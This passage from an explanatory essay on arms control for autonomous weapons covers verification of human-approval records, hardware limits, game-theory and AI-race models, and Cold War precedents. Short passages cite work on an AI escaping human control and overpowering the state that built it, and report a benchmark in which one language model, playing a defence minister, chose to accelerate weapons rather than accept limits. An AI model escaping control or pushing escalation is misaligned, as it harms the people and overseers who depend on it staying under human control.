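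The easiest way to cheat is to leave some drones out of the system. This is risky if the victim recovers the wreckage and asks for a record that doesn't exist, but much safer if the drone sinks or if several armies fly the same model. An army could also have software approve attacks under an operator's name. Fingerprint readers and cameras would make that harder, but the army would own those too. If a drone loses its link, the log may contain only an approval given at launch for "any radar in this area". That record would be genuine, but the treaty would have to say whether such an approval counts.

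### Limits on visible hardware

Negotiators could limit things that inspectors can see, rather than software. They might cap the number of large armed drones, keep uncrewed warships out of certain waters, or ban any attack drone without a radio for human control. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have broken the last rule, since investigators found no components for remote piloting.

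Verifying numerical limits reveals little beyond how many weapons a country has and where they are, much of which satellites already show. Such limits work best for large equipment. An uncrewed warship takes months or years to build and is hard to hide in port, so a rival would probably notice if a navy had thirty when it had declared ten.

Limits on small drones would be harder to verify. The Pentagon plans to buy about 340,000 over two years, and an inspector who spent one minute on each would need about 236 days without a break. An army could hide thousands in an ordinary warehouse. It could also comply with a rule requiring radios by fitting one that the software ignores. Banning the onboard computers would be no easier, because the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone is a commercial product that also runs civilian robots, and a soldier could plug it into a drone shortly before launch.

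Hardware limits also don't distinguish between supervised and autonomous weapons. A cap on large drones would restrict a country that keeps people in the decision to use force as much as one that doesn't. But it would limit how much damage a sudden change of software could do.

### Investigating attacks

Investigators can examine a weapon after an attack without the attacker's consent, since the wreckage usually lands on the victim's territory. The attacker has already lost whatever secrets survive in it. Investigators can often tell from the parts whether a person could have steered the drone. If its memory survives, they may also recover the software and the mission instructions. Recordings of radio signals could show whether the drone was sending video when it struck.

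A lawful attack and a forbidden one can leave the same evidence. With terminal guidance, a pilot marks a tank, the link fails under jamming and the drone completes the attack alone. An autonomous drone that flew into the jammed area and chose the tank itself could leave the same computer and radio in the wreckage, and the same lack of radio contact over the last few hundred metres. Investigators could tell the two attacks apart only from the drone's memory or the pilot's records. An attacker can encrypt the memory or have the drone erase it on impact, and at sea the whole drone may be lost.

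Investigators therefore need the owner's log as well as the wreckage. A treaty could require the owner to produce the log for any strike under investigation, and treat refusal as a violation. Armies would resist this in wartime, and some would offer to open their records only after the fighting ended. An investigation that late could still establish who broke the treaty, but it could not stop a clash between two fleets that each suspected the other of switching off human approval.

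## Whether the risk is a reason for or against arms control

Even if two governments suspect each other of letting warships attack without human approval, neither wants its own ships to start a war by mistake. Supporters of arms control think rivals can build an agreement on this shared interest. Opponents reply that a government afraid of losing control of its weapons will deal with the problem anyway, and that an agreement would mainly restrain the governments that honour it.

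### The shared interest in control

Most arms control requires a state to give up something useful so that its rival will too, but no state benefits from losing control of a weapon. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) warns that military superiority is not the same as security, because interactions between complex, opaque new technologies will produce accidents, unplanned behaviour and sabotage. A navy with better autonomous ships than its rival can still end up in a war because the rival's ships malfunction.

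Each government therefore has a stake in how well its rival controls its weapons. During the Cold War, the United States had good reason to hope that Soviet officers could not launch a missile without orders, even though it would have been glad if Soviet missiles missed. Ding (2024) points out in *Keep your enemies safer* that the two countries cooperated on nuclear safety and security even then.

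The argument is strongest for the most powerful systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists three dangers of racing to build AI far more capable than people. The United States could lose the race, racing could provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or the AI could escape human control, which might be far worse than either. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own premise that such an AI would overpower any army. If so, an uncontrolled AI could overpower the army of the state that built it. They take no position on how likely this is.

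That is a good argument about superintelligence, but it does not apply to most weapons. A malfunctioning drone swarm may sink the wrong ship, but it will not defeat its owner. The shared interest still exists for such weapons, but it is smaller, and a government may decide that the military advantage is worth the risk.

### The case against an agreement

Commanders already want control, since a weapon that ignores orders may attack their own troops. The Pentagon issued the American directive on autonomous weapons without a treaty requiring it. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the same point about the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons by Biden and Xi. They argue that each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and would have done so whatever the other did, and that the two negotiated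 only the timing and setting of the announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander want talks on AI to work the same way, with experts exchanging technical practices and neither side making concessions.

The more familiar objection is that some states would cheat. Writing as the State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, Ford (2020) argued in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* that inspectors could not verify a ban, and that an unverified ban would bind only scrupulous governments. He pointed out that Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons even though they belonged to a treaty that has inspectors, and he feared "*de facto* disarmament by the world's democracies".

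The chemical example supports Ford's objection less than it seems to. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, but it isn't defenceless, because it can answer a chemical attack with other weapons. A ban hurts the states that obey it only if they need the banned weapon to counter a state that cheats. That might be true of drones over a strait where signals are jammed, and Ford's objection is much stronger there.

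### A model with two states

A simple model shows when each side of this argument is right. Its numbers are invented, so it is an illustration and not a forecast. Each of two rival states chooses either restraint, which means that people keep making a certain class of military decisions, or delegation, which hands those decisions to machines. If both restrain themselves, each scores 0. A state that delegates alone gains an advantage *a*, and a state that is alone in restraining itself loses *d*. Each delegator also bears *r*, the expected cost of losing control of its own systems. Finally, each delegation puts a risk *s* on both states, because an accidental war harms both. One state's score is then:

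| | Rival restrains itself | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 0 | −*d* − *s* |
| **State delegates** | *a* − *r* − *s* | −*r* − 2*s* |

A state delegates against a restrained rival if *a* is greater than *r* + *s*. It delegates against a delegating rival if *d* is greater than *r* + *s*. With *a* = 4, *d* = 6 and *s* = 1, the result depends on *r*:

| Own risk *r* | Both restrain | Delegate alone | Restrain alone | Both delegate | What the states do |
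|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −7 | −3 | Both delegate |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −7 | −6 | Each copies the other |
| 7 | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | Both restrain themselves |

**At *r* = 1**, delegating is better whatever the rival does, so both states delegate and score −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would score if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises would not help, because each state would break its own even if it trusted the other's. Only a verifiable treaty would help, but verification need not be perfect. Suppose that a state that cheats scores 2 if undetected and −3 if inspectors catch it, because the rival then delegates too. Cheating is then worse on average than complying if the chance of detection is above 40 per cent. However, inspectors must catch the cheating before the state uses its advantage, which is difficult if cheating takes only an overnight software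 update.

**At *r* = 4**, each state prefers to delegate if its rival does and to hold back if its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, gives the lone cooperator a higher payoff than the lone defector, but their text makes clear that they mean the reverse.) A state will hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. This threshold is 75 per cent at *r* = 3.5 and 25 per cent at *r* = 4.5. Assurance may therefore be enough to persuade both states to hold back, for example through joint visits, advance notice of exercises and a public doctrine that the armed forces visibly train for.

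**At *r* = 7**, both states restrain themselves without any agreement.

The self-restraint argument is therefore right only when *r* is above 5. Below that, commanders can want control, estimate their own risk correctly and still delegate. They also have no reason to count the risk that their choice creates for the rival. When both states delegate at *r* = 1, a third of each state's loss comes from the other's decision, and neither can remove that share through its own caution.

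In the model, the two states are equals, which makes agreement look easier than it often is. For a small state with a much larger enemy, mutual restraint may mean facing a bigger army without the machines that could make up for its own smaller numbers. If having those machines on both sides is worth 4 to the smaller state, it scores 1 when both delegate at *r* = 1, compared with 0 under mutual restraint. It would then have no reason to sign even a perfectly verified treaty, unless the treaty also limited the missiles or landing ships that threaten it.

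Analysts disagree about which case describes the real world, partly because they are considering different systems. An automatic gun on a warship probably has a low *r* and a high *a*, while a machine that can start a nuclear war has a very high *r*. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, presents a negotiation over lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. When each played the defence minister, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits. The benchmark treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for a trust dilemma.

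### When governments underestimate the risk

Governments act on the risk they perceive. If the true *r* is 7 but both governments believe it is 1, both delegate and score −9, the worst result in the table. Neither would have needed a treaty if both had known the true risk.

One mistaken government is enough to do harm. A state that thinks *r* is 1 will delegate. If the true *r* is 4, its better-informed rival then delegates too, because −6 is better than −7. If the true *r* is 7, the rival still holds back and scores −7, which is worse than the mistaken state's −4.

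There is good reason to expect leaders to underestimate the risk of losing control. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) observes that the danger of strategic defeat is immediate, while that of misalignment lies in the future. A leader who gives a future loss of control only a quarter of its proper weight will treat a risk of 4 as 1, and so mistake a trust dilemma for a prisoner's dilemma. The paper also concludes that competition locks rivals into a dangerous race, but this largely follows from its formula for a state's security, which counts only the two sides' capabilities and leaves out the harm from losing control.

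Nobody has a reliable figure for *r*. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how conflict could make losing control of AI more likely, but does not quantify the risk. One government could honestly estimate *r* at 1 and another at 7 from the same evidence.

Talks about accidents and test results could therefore be useful even without a treaty, because a government that learns its risk is higher than it thought may stop delegating military decisions to machines out of self-interest. It will be suspicious of a rival's warnings, though, since a rival that wants to be the only one delegating benefits if others hold back. A rival's account of its own failures is more convincing, because admitting them is embarrassing and may reveal a weakness.

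Making the weapons safer has mixed effects. If better engineering cuts *r* from 4 to 2, two states that were already delegating improve from −6 to −4. But two states that trusted each other and held back would both be tempted to delegate and fall from 0 to −4.

### Models of an AI race

In the two-state model, each side either delegates or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each competitor choose how much safety to give up. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI then causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level.

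A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
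|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and, in all of these examples, when there are fewer teams. Surprisingly, it is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to move faster, and a leader that can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

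Arms control can still have the openness it needs, because the dangerous information in the race model is about capability, while states in a trust dilemma need to know about each other's restraint. This is another reason for inspectors to check records of human approval instead of source code, which reveals how good the weapon is.

The race model also differs from an arms competition because its race ends when one team wins, and only the winner's safety matters. When two armies field autonomous weapons, both keep them, and the risks from both continue for years.

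*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice for two states, between pausing work on superintelligence and racing ahead with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Its formulas produce the same three cases as the model above. If the states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, both race when a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Both pause when it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, and in between each copies the other. If losing the race is only 70 per cent as bad, these limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

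Roussel and colleagues find a fourth case, in which one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the state behind it races because it sees a chance to catch up. This could happen with weapons too, so restraint by the stronger power may not encourage the weaker one to follow.

Some argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see the risk as serious. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and Biden's executive order on AI that year. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so governments have not consistently come to see the risk as more serious.

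RAND researchers have also modelled the race to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. The models differ less than their titles suggest, and mostly because they make different assumptions about how harmful a loss of control would be.

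### Why past limits held or failed

The history of arms control is better evidence than models with assumed payoffs. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present and concludes that states want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. Whether the limit lasts depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can follow it in practice, whether states can see that others are keeping it, and how many states must take part.

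A weapon's usefulness matters most in whether states give it up. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but the weapon was so effective that armies used it widely by the end of the twelfth century. States have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible than gas, because no other weapon can do what they do. But states sometimes give up useful weapons. Gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which slows soldiers down and spoils their aim, yet most armies have not used it since the First World War.

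Fear of retaliation seems to have done more than law to prevent the use of gas. Nazi Germany murdered people with it on an enormous scale but never used it against powers that could reply in kind. Hitler also held back from bombing British cities at first. Both sides kept to this limit until a navigation error led German bombers to hit central London at night and Britain retaliated. Any limit that depends on machines making no mistakes could collapse in the same way.

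Simple bans have usually lasted longer than rules for particular uses. States tried to restrict how submarines and bombers attacked, but crews found the rules impractical in war and eventually ignored them. The narrow ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held so far, and armies may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. Complicated treaties have also worked, mostly between Washington and Moscow, where only two governments had to agree and the rules applied to peacetime stockpiles.

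Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has had little or no effect on its success. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept informal understandings, including the American and Soviet decisions not to pursue neutron bombs. If they are right, diplomats may be focusing too much on whether the instrument due in 2028 will be binding and too little on whether its rules are clear enough for an army to follow. Binding law does, however, give national courts and legislatures something to enforce.

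Countries can also leave a successful ban. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Their governments thought they now needed mines more, even though the weapons were as cruel as before.

By these standards, autonomous weapons are a hard case for arms control because they are useful, many countries can build them, and outsiders cannot see the software that makes them autonomous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with the 1987 missile treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that confidence-building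 measures may suit the present better. By contrast, *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits, and that binding rules are difficult but feasible.

### The hotline, nuclear locks and the Incidents at Sea agreement

Some of the most useful Cold War measures banned no weapon. They helped governments to keep control of the weapons they already had.

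During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, important messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link, the next year. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were heading there to investigate, so that the Soviets would not mistake the flight for an intervention.

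In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm one without a code from higher command. The United States adopted this restraint without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and American officials spoke openly about the locks partly because they hoped Moscow would copy them. The locks made an unauthorised launch less likely without reducing the number of weapons.

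But armed forces do not always welcome such control. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the US Air Force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that the code could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the commanders feared being unable to launch more than they feared an unauthorised launch, and civilian leaders could not rely on them to restrain themselves.

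The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a danger much like that of the autonomous patrol boats. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships two days in a row. The agreement required crews to keep clear of the other side's formations, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss violations. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

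In the model's terms, the locks reduced *r*, and the hotline and the naval agreement reduced *s*. None of them required either side to give up a weapon it needed for deterrence, which helps explain why governments accepted them during a bitter rivalry.

Rules like those of 1972 could apply to uncrewed ships. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states agree on how autonomous vessels should behave near other ships and how they should signal that they are about to use force. Each navy could program the rules in its own way, because its rival would only need to watch how the vessels behaved. However, a software update could quickly change that behaviour.

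### Four limits compared

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a useful test for an agreement on AI, which is how much the first state to break it would gain. The table applies that test to four possible limits, along with their cost to deterrence and the kind of control they protect:

| Limit | Cost to deterrence | Control it protects | Gain from breaking it |
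|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | High | Single strikes and escalation | Large |
| Human decision on nuclear launch | Very low for most nuclear powers | Escalation to nuclear war | Small |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that attack people | Low at sea, higher on a land front | Single strikes | Moderate |
| Crisis channels | Almost none | Escalation that takes hours | Very small |

**A full ban** would be simple, but it would forbid the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* calls it foolish to give up weapons that may decide between survival and defeat. Exempting such defences would be sensible, but governments would then argue over what counts as defensive. Most of the banned weapons probably have a low *r*, so states would need strong verification where it is hardest to provide. The ban would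 also leave a large gap, because an officer could still approve one of the software's targets every 20 seconds.

A rule that a person must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is easier to justify. In *Taming the Terminator*, Chang (2025) favours narrow prohibitions of this kind, combined with voluntary technical standards for less dangerous uses. A state that keeps missile submarines at sea would lose little by accepting the rule. A state that wants to back up an invasion with the threat of automated launch would lose the most, and its rivals have good reason to want the rule.

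Outsiders could not inspect a nuclear command system to check compliance with a rule requiring human control of nuclear weapons, but a state would gain little by breaking the rule in secret, because a secret threat deters nobody. The main objection is that most nuclear powers would keep a person in charge anyway, but a rule could restrain a later leader who underestimates the risk, and it would give Russia a commitment to join. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) also proposes that American and Chinese experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. The hardest question for them would be how much of the warning that reaches a president should be allowed to come from software.

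**A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people** would do the most to protect civilians and soldiers trying to surrender. The Brookings essay models it on the land mine treaty, which bans mines that target people but allows those designed for vehicles. The rule is fairly clear, and many people find the idea of a machine hunting humans repugnant. Scharre and Lamberth's history suggests that this repugnance would help the ban succeed. The ban would weaken Taiwan's defense only slightly, because its drones would mainly attack ships. It would weaken Ukraine's more, since much of the fighting there is against small groups of infantry. An army could also break the ban without new hardware, by changing a drone's software so that it looks for people instead of trucks. The ban also wouldn't prevent two autonomous patrol boats from firing at each other.

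**Crisis channels** require the smallest concessions. CNAS argues that talks could help the United States and China tell an accident from an intended attack, for example after a collision between drone ships. It acknowledges China's poor record on earlier promises, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. That record is a smaller problem for a channel than for a ban, because a state can agree to a channel without giving up any weapons. Even so, China declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

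A state could also misuse the channel by sending a drone to test its rival's defences and then reporting a malfunction. Records from the drone might help the rival decide whether to believe the report, but they would take time to produce and could reveal how the drone works.

No channel, including the one that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, is fast enough to stop an automated exchange of fire between patrol boats. Rules of behaviour like those of 1972 might keep the boats far enough apart to prevent the first shot, and whenever their boats met, each navy could see whether the other was obeying the rules.
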